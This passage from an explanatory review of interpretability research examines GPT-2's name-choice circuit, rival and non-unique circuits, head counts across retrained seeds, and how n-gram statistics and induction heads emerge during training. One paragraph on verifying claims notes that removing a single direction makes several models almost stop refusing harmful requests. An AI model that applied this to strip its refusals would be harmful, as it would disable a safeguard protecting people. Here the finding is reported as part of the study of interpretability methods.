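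If so, removing the feature should raise accuracy. The audit subtracted the feature's contribution at every token of the 45 prompts about keys, and accuracy fell from three right answers (6.7%) to two (4.4%). Accuracy on the other prompts did not change.

The counts already gave some reason for doubt. The feature was active on 42 failures and 3 successes, the same numbers as for the prompts about keys, so it seems to respond to the word "keys" whether or not GPT-2 goes on to fail. It was also the strongest marker of failure in only one of the five samples, and three other features were strongest in the other four. The autoencoder also didn't reveal anything that was hidden in the raw activations. A simple classifier predicted failures equally well from the 768 numbers of the residual stream (0.929) and from the top 100 features (0.927), on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

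There is much better evidence that the word itself causes failures. The audit's program picked the object at random for each prompt, so prompts about keys should not differ systematically from the others in names or templates. Changing the object is therefore an experiment on the word. The comparison of feature strengths shows only a correlation, and experimenting on the feature did not correct GPT-2's failures.

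This doesn't entirely rule out a role for layer 8. The error may still arise before that layer, or several features may carry it together, in which case removing one would change little. Zhang and colleagues gathered stronger evidence in their work on the object. They changed the object's information inside the circuit, saw the answer change, and then blocked one route to measure how much of the effect passed through it.

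### Prompts that repeat both names

Wang and colleagues used their account to look for prompts that would make GPT-2 make mistakes. If the model avoids whichever name occurs twice, repeating the other name too should cause errors. They added a short sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the two halves of the prompt. As a control, they used the same sentences about John.

| Added sentence | Average logit difference | GPT-2 prefers the wrong name |
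|---|---|---|
| None | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| About John (control) | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| About Mary | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The control shows that the extra sentence alone does no harm. The account correctly predicted a weakness, although Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found such simple examples without the account.

But GPT-2 does better on these prompts than the published three-step algorithm would. The algorithm would remove both names, leaving no basis for choosing between them, yet GPT-2 gives the correct name the higher probability 76.6% of the time. With "Mary was happy" added to the running example, GPT-2 gives " Mary" a probability of about 89%.

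The heads in the circuit don't carry out the algorithm quite as the three steps suggest, which may explain part of this. The published circuit includes duplicate-token and induction heads only at the second " John". When researchers run the circuit alone, they replace those heads' outputs everywhere else, including at the second " Mary", with averages from three-name prompts. The circuit should therefore have trouble detecting that " Mary" is repeated, and may still avoid " John" as usual. It could get the right answer on these prompts because of how researchers isolated it from the model.

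The full model has no such restriction. Wang and colleagues found that its S-inhibition heads attend to the second " Mary" as well as the second " John", which never happens in their original prompts or in the three-name ones. They say they don't fully understand what happens next. The account explains why GPT-2 becomes less certain, but not why it usually still ranks " Mary" above " John".

### Moving a circuit to other prompts

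*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, also from May 2026, tested more systematically whether circuits carry over. It made several variants of each of four tasks, found a circuit for each variant, and ran it on the others. Each circuit kept 5% of the model's connections, about 1,600 in GPT-2. Faithfulness was 1 for a perfect match with the full model's logit difference and 0 for an empty circuit. A transfer counted as a failure if a circuit from another variant scored lower than the variant's own circuit by more than chance variation in the test prompts would explain.

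Across three models, 43 of the 136 pairs of variants transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. For GPT-2's name task, six of the seven pairs transferred in one direction and one in neither. That last pair compared ordinary names with labels. With labels, the running example begins "When Person X and Person Y" and ends "Person X gave a drink to Person".

The main results come from EAP-IG, the gradient method. For GPT-2's name task, the study also used a slower search that measures each connection's effect directly. The table compares the two methods. Each cell gives the imported circuit's score, then the score of the variant's own circuit.

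| Circuit found on | Tested on | EAP-IG | Direct search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Letters | 0.56 / 0.83 | 0.62 / 0.90 |
| Letters | Names | 0.60 / 0.73 | 0.65 / 0.94 |
| Mary and John … John | John and Mary … John | 0.52 / 0.85 | 0.54 / 0.94 |
| John and Mary … John | Mary and John … John | 0.55 / 0.59 | 0.93 / 0.87 |
| Ordinary prompts | Both names repeated | 0.61 / 0.56 | 0.95 / 0.92 |
| Both names repeated | Ordinary prompts | 0.55 / 0.73 | 0.94 / 0.94 |

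The difference between names and letters appears with both methods. It can't be due to difficulty, because GPT-2 is right about 99% of the time or more on both variants. The two EAP-IG circuits also share only 30% of their combined connections, compared with 58% for circuits found on two halves of the same variant. GPT-2 may have an easier way to handle the letters. The prompt ends in " Person", and X and Y have both followed that word earlier in the prompt, so ordinary induction heads could promote both candidates.

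Name order also has a consistent effect. A circuit found on prompts with the running example's name order does poorly on prompts with the other order, while a circuit found on the other order works on both. One circuit may contain most of what the other needs, so this result need not mean that GPT-2 has two separate mechanisms.

The last two rows are a reason to be cautious about the count of failures. The circuit that EAP-IG finds for prompts that repeat both names fails on ordinary prompts, but the circuits found by the direct search transfer in both directions with almost no loss. The EAP-IG failure is therefore probably due more to the search than to GPT-2. Several of the EAP-IG circuits were weak even on their own prompts. The one for repeated names scored only 0.56 on its own variant, where the circuit from the John-first order scored 0.89.

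If the direct search is right, mostly the same connections handle prompts with one repeated name and prompts with two. In that case, the list of parts generalises better than the three-step algorithm meant to summarise it.

But good scores on a varied set of prompts don't show that one mechanism handles them all. The study also searched for a GPT-2 circuit on a mixture of two tasks, half name prompts and half repeated sequences. By itself, the name circuit scored 0.24 on sequences, and the sequence circuit scored −0.47 on names. The circuit from the mixture scored 0.63 on both. It contained parts of two circuits that were of little use on each other's task, and this couldn't be seen from its score.

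### How far the claim was meant to reach

A defender of the published circuit can reply that Wang and colleagues claimed it only for their own templates. They computed all their main scores on those prompts and said that the prompts with two repeated names went beyond their analysis. This is a fair answer to the results for letters, because a circuit for choosing between two names can be right even though GPT-2 handles "Person X" differently.

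The reply doesn't work for the errors, because Zhang and colleagues followed the standard recipe for the task, with 15 templates and both name orders. The sentence about Sara and Courtney is therefore the kind of prompt the circuit was meant to cover. If the claim were narrowed further, to prompts that GPT-2 gets right, the errors would no longer count against the circuit, but the circuit couldn't be used to explain them. Wang and colleagues' own reasons for studying mechanisms included predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs and finding and fixing errors.

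The later-year circuit shows that an explanation can cover a model's mistakes. GPT-2 makes no errors on that task's standard prompts, so Zhang and colleagues could not include the task. But on Hanna and colleagues' reworded prompts, where GPT-2 wrongly gives a later year, their circuit recovered over 90% of that behaviour. Those mistakes come from GPT-2 using the circuit on prompts where a later year is the wrong answer. Many of the name errors instead depend on influences that the published circuit leaves out, so it can't reproduce them, however accurately it describes the parts it includes.

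*Data-driven Circuit Discovery* groups prompts by which of the model's connections matter for each one, then finds a circuit for every group. On a mixture of name and sequence prompts in GPT-2, this produced seven groups, none of which contained both tasks. The results were less clear within the name task, where two groups consisted of letter prompts but only one of their circuits worked best on letter prompts. The study also leaves open how to assign a new prompt to a group, so nobody can say beforehand which circuit should explain GPT-2's answer to it.

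## Whether the explanation is the only one

A circuit could pass every test so far while other circuits in GPT-2 also pass, in which case we couldn't tell from the tests which one the model uses. A circuit could also correctly describe GPT-2 but not an equally good model trained the same way. It would then describe the result of one training run rather than a general way of choosing between names. Researchers have studied both possibilities, and their answers depend heavily on what they count as a different explanation.

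### Many explanations of one tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual tests single out one explanation. They borrowed the term "identifiability" from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. Explanations can differ without conflicting if they answer different questions or simplify to different degrees, so the researchers compared explanations that matched in both respects. Two such explanations counted as incompatible if they described different algorithms or placed the algorithm in different parts of the network.

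Nearly all the candidate explanations can be searched only in a very small network. Researchers trained one, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then searched it in two ways.

One search started by running every possible subnetwork by itself, and found 85 subnetworks, or circuits, that always gave the right answer. The next step was to interpret every neuron in each circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, 536 interpretations per circuit were consistent with the activations, for a total of about 45,500.

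The other search started from algorithms. XOR can be built in several ways, for example as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The researchers took two such algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like the intermediate gates when activations were swapped between inputs. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 ways of matching them to the neurons. The test therefore supports two different accounts of what the network computes on the way to its answer.

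The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

These counts are high partly because two circuits that differ by a single connection count separately. The networks also had far more capacity than one gate needs. When they were trained on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell with each added gate, but only up to four gates. GPT-2 has to predict all kinds of text, so it may have less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

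They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so. Choosing the smallest explanation does little to help someone who wants to know what the network really does, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an explanation that describes a different algorithm.

### Rival circuits inside GPT-2

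Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rivals in GPT-2 itself. For them, two circuits are different if they share few connections, whatever those connections compute. Each circuit had to do the name task with all other connections set to zero, and an answer was right if the correct name ranked above the other one. Their search learns an on–off gate for every connection by minimising

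L = L_fidelity + λₛ · L_sparsity + λ_c · L_complete + λₒ · L_overlap

The first three terms reward giving right answers, using few connections, and leaving the rest of the model unable to do the task. The last term penalises reusing connections from an earlier circuit.

The search found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both answered every prompt correctly. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections found in either one. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. Over 20 runs, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy, and only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

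Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has many mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation, unlike the backup heads in the published circuit. Their results give some reason to doubt this. Removing either circuit from GPT-2 lowered accuracy to about 46%, which is close to guessing. Removing the first leaves 1,193 of the second's 1,289 connections in place, so if the second were an independent mechanism, GPT-2 should still have been able to do the task. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is inactive.

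The 11 connections common to all 20 runs scored over 90% by themselves, and three of them alone scored 86.7%. These three run from the embedding to MLP 0, from MLP 0 to the values of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. In the intact model, 10.7 is the copy-suppression head and lowers the right name's score. With only these three connections active, its queries and keys receive no input, so it probably attends to all positions equally and lowers each word's score in proportion to how often the word occurs. " John" occurs twice and " Mary" once, so " Mary" ends up with the higher score. If so, the three connections get the right answer by a method that depends on the rest of GPT-2 being switched off.

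GPT-2 stayed at 99.8% or above when any one of the three was missing, but fell to about 31% when any two were missing. A search that had to avoid all three failed on the full task, but succeeded when Chen and colleagues treated the two name orders as separate tasks.

They also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. If the right name's lead is roughly a sum of contributions, a circuit answers correctly whenever its part of the sum is positive. GPT-2 has about 32,000 connections, which can form an astronomical number of subsets. Many subsets with little in common must therefore give nearly the same total. This is a convincing argument that many circuits will pass the test, but it also suggests that the test is easy to pass, since these subsets could be different samples from a single computation.

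Fewer different circuits qualify as explanations when a circuit must reproduce more of GPT-2's behavior. When Edge Pruning optimized only for choosing the right name, the two least similar circuits it found shared 6% of their combined connections. The figure was 34% when it optimized for matching GPT-2's whole output distribution.

### When different circuits do the same thing

Comparing lists of connections can't show whether two circuits compute something different. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested for such differences in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, giving D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers used five conditions, with tokens drawn from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training text, and a mixed control. They ran three ACDC searches for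 each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits.

In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands gave at least 99% of the circuits' performance by themselves. Circuits for rare tokens were larger, and each band had connections that the others lacked. These differences suggested specialisation, but adding one band's special connections improved performance on the other bands too. Activations could also be exchanged between bands without harm.

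A negative result like this is only useful if the tests can detect a real difference. The researchers therefore trained small transformers either to copy from the prompt or to use a memorised table, depending on a cue. The same tests correctly found two mechanisms in these models. They could still miss an advantage smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points, and they did not cover token positions or features within a component.

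Testing two circuits on each other's prompts is a better way to tell whether they really differ than measuring their overlap. Some do differ by this test. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, all three models had at least one pair of name-task variants where neither circuit worked on the other's prompts.

Whether a circuit is stable across examples or unique to a task may also depend on the size of its units. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits of whole components (attention heads and MLPs) with circuits of single neurons in Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models. The same components recurred across examples of a task, but removing them damaged performance on an unrelated task about as much as on the original one. The neurons were specific to a task but changed from example to example.

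### Three heads in GPT-2, two in its retrained copies

*The price of knowing how a network computes*, from November 2026, asks a narrower question that has a definite answer: how many attention heads does it take to carry the choice of name? The study pairs each prompt with a contrast prompt that repeats the other name. It then takes a set S of heads and replaces their outputs at the last token with their outputs on the contrast prompt. The exchange succeeds if the model now prefers the contrast prompt's answer. Let μ(S) be the share of prompt pairs on which it succeeds. The circuit size at a threshold τ is then

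M(τ) = the number of heads in the smallest S with μ(S) > τ

The main threshold is 0.9. The study tested every subset of GPT-2's 14 most influential heads on 2,048 prompt pairs, which took 33.6 million interventions, and then tested each of the 144 heads alone and in every pair. It did the same for five models with GPT-2's architecture, which Stanford researchers had trained using the same recipe but different random seeds. The table shows the highest success rate for sets of each size.

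| Model | Task accuracy | One head | Two heads | Three heads | Smallest set above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.6% | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 8.7, 9.0 |

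Measuring accuracy would not have revealed any of this. GPT-2 needs three heads, all of them S-inhibition heads in the published circuit. Each retrained model needs two, and in each, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs is enough. So a demanding test on a few heads can have a single answer, even though thousands of connections can be combined into rival circuits.

Heads can be compared across models by layer but not by number, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. By layer, the five copies resemble each other more than they resemble GPT-2. Each copy has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10, while GPT-2's three are in layers 7 and 8. Besides having different seeds, the copies were trained on OpenWebText rather than OpenAI's own data and scale their attention scores differently, so the difference between three heads and two may not be due to chance.

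Some of the counts also depend on small margins. GPT-2's three heads clear the threshold by half a percentage point. That figure is exact for those 2,048 pairs, but a fresh sample of the same size would typically differ by about 0.6 points, which could raise the count from three to four. At a threshold of 0.95, GPT-2 needs four of its 14 candidate heads, and two of the retrained models need three. The difference in how much two heads can achieve is much larger, since no two heads in GPT-2 get beyond 47%, while every copy has two that exceed 90%.

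### Ten runs that differ only in their seed

Pythia-160m is about the same size as GPT-2 and also has 12 layers of 12 heads. Its developers released ten training runs that differ only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. After training, all ten models chose the right name on 91–99% of prompts. On 1,000 prompt pairs, one head was enough in two runs, two heads were needed in four runs, and three heads were needed in three runs. In the remaining run, no two heads were enough, and the smallest set the search found had five. The best single head succeeded on 99.4% of prompt pairs in one run and 23.6% in another.

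Results varied on other tasks too. Choosing between "is" and "are", or between "she" and "he", took two to four heads depending on the run. For continuing a repeated pair of random words, the search found no set of fewer than twelve heads in any run.

The mechanism can also change within one training run while the behaviour stays about the same. In the original Pythia run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. Over that period, the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. The smallest set of heads found changed size twelve times between checkpoints, ranging from one head to five.

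The circuit size can change even when the model changes little. In the copy with seed 21, the best pair scored 95.8%, 93.7%, 94.4%, 94.0% and 96.3% at five late checkpoints. Because the threshold was 95%, the circuit size went from two to three and back, though the model had changed little. However, no choice of threshold could produce a fall from 93% to 29%.

All these results describe how computation at the last token is divided among heads. They don't show that the runs use different algorithms, because one head that carries the whole signal could implement the same algorithm as three that each carry part of it. The head count also ignores MLPs and everything that happens at earlier tokens.

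### What it takes to establish a count

Showing that GPT-2 needs three heads means showing that some set of three heads is enough and that no smaller set is. The first takes only one example, which the study calls a witness, while the second requires ruling out every head on its own and every pair.

Suppose a researcher draws prompts one at a time and wants a rule for when to stop and accept the claim, with at most a probability α of accepting it if it is false. To confirm a witness with success rate μ, the rule needs on average at least

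ln(1/α) / KL(μ, τ) ≈ 2τ(1 − τ) · ln(1/α) / (μ − τ)²

interventions. Here KL is the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities μ and τ, and the approximation holds when these are close. With τ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, a gap of one percentage point costs at least 5,200 interventions on average, and half a point costs about four times as many. The cost thus depends on how far the best set is from the threshold and not on how clear the difference between two heads and three may seem. In simulated tests, confirming GPT-2's three heads typically took about 94,000 interventions. Confirming the pair in seed 81, which clears the threshold by 7.5 points, took 391.

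Researchers normally estimate a success rate from a fixed batch of prompts, which is unreliable when the true rate is near the threshold. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, the estimate still supported it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. This is about what one would expect, because a success rate near 90% measured on 100 prompts has a standard error of three points. The study's stopping rule accepted no such claim in 3,600 tests on the six GPT-2 models.

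The study then tried the method on seven newer models, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, where nobody had the exact answers. It used a search to find candidate sets of heads and a pilot to predict how many interventions each claim would need. The study recorded the claims and predictions before testing them on new prompts. It confirmed 220 of 223 claims that a set was enough, and for 89% of these the number of interventions fell within the predicted range. The three unconfirmed claims all had success rates within about 0.1 points of the threshold after 200,000 interventions.

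Ruling out smaller sets took more computation. Ruling out every single head took about a thousand interventions per model, and ruling out every pair took 110,000 to 330,000. In six of the 16 combinations of model and task, every set smaller than the one found was ruled out, which established the exact minimum size. For recalling capital cities, that minimum was two heads in the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and three in the versions with 0.5 and 3 billion. All three models were at least 99.9% accurate.

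The same logic applies to claims about safety. Five of the models refused 65–91% of harmful requests before a single direction was removed, and at most 1.4% afterward. For each model, 120 to 200 tests were enough to confirm that removing some single direction leaves more than 90% of harmful requests unrefused. Finding one such direction is enough to establish that claim, but it does not rule out others that would work as well.

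### What stays the same across models

If the heads vary this much, a description in terms of heads may be too detailed to carry over from one model to another. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores*, from February 2026, looks instead for a core, a small set of directions in the residual stream that is necessary and sufficient for a task. The method finds directions along which activations vary a lot and which strongly affect the answer. It then tests these directions by removing either them or everything else.

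In a toy experiment, three one-layer transformers that learned the same simple random process from different seeds stored the same information in different places. Each used a three-dimensional core, and the cores lay almost at right angles to each other in the models' 64-dimensional spaces. After a suitable change of coordinates, the contents of the cores correlated at about 0.99.

The study then compared GPT-2 small, medium and large with Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. In each model, one direction was enough for subject-verb agreement. Flipping it while a model wrote text produced sentences such as "all men is created equal". Positions along this direction correlated between models at 0.62 to 0.97. Some correlation is expected, because any model that gets agreement right must separate singular from plural somewhere. The correlations stayed positive after the study removed the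 effects of the subject's number and a distracting noun's number, which is better evidence of a shared representation.

The name task is a harder test because it takes several steps. All six models had cores at the second " John" and at the last token, with 16 to 143 dimensions in total. Flipping either core reversed the choice of name. The study fitted a linear map from the first core to the second and used it to predict how the second would respond to changes in the first. A model's own map explained 77% of the response on average. Another model's map explained 60% after the study aligned the two models' activations, and none when the alignment was shuffled.

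So the models seem to pass similar information from the repeated name to the end of the sentence, in forms that a linear map can translate. The similarity concerns only what passes between these two positions, and a map from another model leaves more of the response unexplained. The models could still use different numbers of heads, since one head or five could write to the same core. But GPT-2 small is the only model in both this study and the one that counted heads. Neither study tested whether the ten Pythia runs, whose counts ranged from one to five heads, share a core.

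### A smaller copy of GPT-2

DistilGPT-2 is a six-layer model that started with copies of every other layer of GPT-2 and then learned to imitate GPT-2's output probabilities. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) tested it on the two tasks with the best-known circuits.

| Task | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Name: right name ranked first of the two | 94.8% | 35.2% |
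| Name: average logit difference | 2.94 | −0.47 |
| Later year: accuracy | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| Later year: probability on later years | 0.855 | 0.750 |

On the name task, DistilGPT-2 does worse than guessing, and none of its heads attended to the right name as a name mover does. The model may simply predict the name that has appeared more often, though Faumi and Sumanathilaka did not test this. They suggest that the name circuit is too deep for six layers, while the later-year circuit can be compressed. But depth alone may not be the reason, because six layers could in principle fit the longest chain in the published name circuit, which has four steps of attention, from previous-token heads to name movers.

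On the later-year task, the largest contributions came from layer 9 in GPT-2 and layer 4 in DistilGPT-2. The attention patterns of GPT-2's head 9.1 and DistilGPT-2's head 4.1 had an average correlation of 0.945. Faumi and Sumanathilaka call this an active remapping of the comparison into a shallower model. A simpler possible explanation is that DistilGPT-2's layer 4 started as a copy of GPT-2's layer 9, and training preserved the inherited head. This would also explain why both heads are number 1 in their layers.

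The match also covers only part of the circuit. Hanna and colleagues found that head 9.1 passes on the start year and that the MLPs do the comparing. A similar attention pattern shows that both heads attend to the start year, but not that the MLPs after them work in the same way. Faumi and Sumanathilaka acknowledge that they have not traced the full chain in DistilGPT-2, and that their name-task result does not rule out another mechanism handling part of the task.

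## How GPT-2's patterns form during training

OpenAI released GPT-2 without checkpoints from earlier in training and never published the training text, so researchers study other models to infer how its patterns formed. The closest are five copies of GPT-2 small trained by a Stanford project called Mistral. *The price of knowing how a network computes* counted heads in these same five models, and *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that they were trained on 209 billion tokens of OpenWebText. Many other findings come from the Pythia models, which differ from GPT-2 in design and training text but have 154 public checkpoints each.

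### From single words to longer sequences

The simplest way to predict text is to count. An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it. For n = 2, the probability of w after v is

P(w | v) = count of "v w" / count of "v"

An n-gram model with n = 1 ignores the context and assigns each word a probability equal to its overall frequency. Researchers compare a neural network with n-gram models at each checkpoint to see what it has learned.

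Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five models with GPT-2 small's architecture on web text, using their own tokeniser, and saved 222 checkpoints of each. At every checkpoint they measured the surprisal, −log₂ P(w), of a million tokens in context. They correlated these values with the surprisals from n-gram models of the same training text. The correlation with single-word frequencies peaked around step 1,000 of 1,000,000. The correlations with models of two-, three-, four- and five-token sequences peaked later, in that order.

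The models' output changed in a similar way. After 100 steps, 99.8% of it was "the", commas and full stops. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of their completions contained the phrase "of the first". The models generally wrote coherent sentences by step 10,000.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) found the same order in 1,418 checkpoints (*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*). The checkpoints came from models that included the Stanford copies, Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, and small models of two non-transformer designs. The test sentences did not occur in any model's training data. As the models' predictions came to correlate more with the statistics of longer sequences, they correlated less with those of shorter ones, so the models were moving away from the simpler statistics as they learned the more complex ones.

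Michaelov and colleagues also fitted a formula to each checkpoint:

log P(w) ≈ b₀ + b₁ · log P₁(w) + b₅ · log P₅(w) + bₛ · s(w)

P₁ is the word's frequency, P₅ is its probability given the four words before it, and s is its similarity in meaning to the context. Early in training, b₁ rises steeply while b₅ does not. Then b₁ falls and b₅ rises before both level off. The formula fits best when b₁ peaks, where it explains 86–98% of the variation in log probability, depending on the model. After the first steps of training, it always explains at least half of the variation.

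A good fit on ordinary words is weak evidence of a good fit in a case like Mary and John. The four words before the answer are "gave a drink to" no matter which name the sentence repeats, so P₁ and P₅ would give the same preference in both cases.

Correlations also don't show whether a model relies on a statistic or merely makes predictions that match it. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) tested this more directly by giving Pythia models artificial text generated using only the frequencies of single tokens or token pairs. The models became better at predicting this text early in training, then worse, as one would expect if they had begun to rely on structure that the artificial text lacks. Later they improved again and did better than before. Belrose and colleagues attribute this later improvement to in-context learning, the ability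 to use earlier parts of a text to predict later parts.

They also offer a mathematical reason for the order. The average loss over inputs x with mean μ can be expanded as

E[L(x)] = Σ_α (∂^α L)(μ) / α! · E[(x − μ)^α]

Each term multiplies a derivative of the loss by a moment, which describes how inputs vary, alone or together. Suppose a vector encodes each token with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. The average of the entry for " Barack" is then the frequency of " Barack", and the average of that entry times the entry for " Obama" at the next position is the frequency of the pair. Belrose and colleagues prove that n-gram frequencies correspond to moments in this way. The factorials make the terms for long sequences small at first, so the terms for short ones should matter sooner. This last step is plausible but not proven, because it assumes that the derivatives behave well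 at the start of training.

*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that a science of AI must study training, raises the simpler possibility that networks first learn whatever occurs most often, and that simple patterns are just more common. Chang and colleagues' results also fit this explanation, because their models learned frequent tokens earlier than rare ones.

Frequency continues to matter after the early stages. Michaelov and colleagues' larger models still gave common words more probability than their five-word statistics justified. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found a grammatical example when they compared the probabilities that the Stanford copies gave to correct and incorrect forms, such as "I am" and "I are". The preference for correct forms began to grow before 100 million tokens and levelled off at about 10 billion. But after "This book is", all five copies ended up favouring "my"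 over "mine", probably because "is my" is much more common in the training text.

The order of learning varies little between runs. Surprisals from Chang and colleagues' five models correlated above 0.95 with one another at every checkpoint after step 1,000. The models were most alike when they matched single-word frequencies, diverged until they came close to five-token statistics, and then slowly converged. Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes similar phases in Pythia runs with different seeds, though the smallest models converged less at the end.

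### The part that carries word pairs

A model that has moved beyond word pairs may still contain the machinery for predicting them. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for it in several models, including OpenAI's own GPT-2. They froze the weights and trained a mask M that keeps some parameters and sets the rest to zero, minimising

cross-entropy(word-pair probabilities, masked model) + λ · ‖M‖₁ / |M|

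The second term penalises keeping parameters, and the mask leaves the embeddings unchanged. In GPT-2 small, the best masked model's surprisals correlated with those of a word-pair model at 0.979, compared with 0.624 for the full model. In every model tested, regardless of size, the correlation stopped improving once the mask kept about 10 million parameters.

Most of these parameters are in MLPs, and the first MLP has the largest share. This is consistent with GPT-2's direct path from embedding to output being unable to distinguish a pair of tokens from the same pair reversed, which leaves other parts of the model to do so.

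Chang and Bergen then removed the subnetwork from the full models. This damaged predictions about as much as removing a slightly larger subnetwork chosen to preserve the whole model's predictions. The models then repeated a single common token. Removing a random set of parameters of the same size and layout had almost no effect. The subnetwork's parameters are clearly important, but not necessarily because of word pairs. The first MLP feeds every later layer, so damaging it could disrupt many other computations.

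Training the mask may also create some of the behaviour it finds. Using the same search, Chang and Bergen found word-pair subnetworks in untrained models, particularly when they gave the models trained embeddings, although the correlations were lower.

In Pythia 1B, the subnetworks became most efficient around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions most resembled word pairs. Around step 4,000, 500,000 parameters gave a correlation of about 0.949, compared with 0.919 at the end of training. A retrained GPT-2 small followed a similar course. The models evidently kept learning word pairs after their output became more sophisticated. Chang and Bergen suggest that training later reused some of the parameters for subtler predictions.

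### The sudden appearance of induction heads

Induction heads, which copy whatever followed the current token earlier in the text, form much more abruptly. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers of up to 13 billion parameters through training, with one run per model. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th.

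The difference in loss between the two positions was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. It rose to roughly 0.4 by 5 billion tokens and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as probable at the later position as at the earlier one. Heads that could continue repeated random sequences formed during the same period, and a bump appeared in the loss curve. One-layer models showed none of these changes, because an induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer.

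For example, on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at "Mrs Potter", because both earlier occurrences of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley".

Two changes at the same time could share a cause, so Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture to make induction easier. They let each head mix the key at position j with the one before it:

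new kⱼ = σ(α) · kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) · kⱼ₋₁

Here α is a learned number and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. A head can now match on the preceding token without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier in training.

Olsson and colleagues also removed heads from small models. In models without MLPs, nearly all the in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. They call the evidence for such a large role only suggestive in small models with MLPs. They didn't remove heads from the largest models, where the evidence is mainly timing. They also point out that the constant score after 5 billion tokens doesn't show that the same heads still produce most of the in-context learning at the end of training.

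Later work has narrowed the claim. "In-context learning" can also mean learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites a 2025 study by Yin and Steinhardt that credits this ability to a different set of attention heads, called function vector heads. Induction heads could still account for much of the fall in loss over a long text, which is what Olsson and colleagues measured.

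None of the 34 models was GPT-2, and unlike GPT-2, they do not add position vectors to the residual stream. Olsson and colleagues report signs of a second induction mechanism in GPT-2 that uses those vectors. In this mechanism, a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. The results from the 34 models therefore can't show when this mechanism forms.

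### Predicting when they appear

Aoyama and colleagues asked what determines the timing. They trained GPT-2-style models with 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, and added existing models with up to 7 billion parameters. They varied the batch size B (the number of sequences per update) and the context size C (the number of tokens per sequence). The number of updates before induction heads began to form was about

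U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

With larger batches or longer contexts, the heads therefore form after fewer updates but more total tokens, since N = U · B · C. Model size made no significant difference. Predicted and observed values of N correlated at 0.986, but this somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy because both values contain the factor B · C, which varied enormously between models.

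According to Michaelov and colleagues, the Stanford copies were trained on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step. With these settings, the formula predicts that induction heads start to form at about step 780, after some 400 million tokens. However, it predicts nearly the same number of tokens for the small models of Olsson and colleagues, whose induction heads formed at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. One possible reason is that the learning rate in those models was still rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens, which the formula does not account for. Those models also used contexts of 8,192 tokens, four times longer than any that Aoyama and colleagues trained with.

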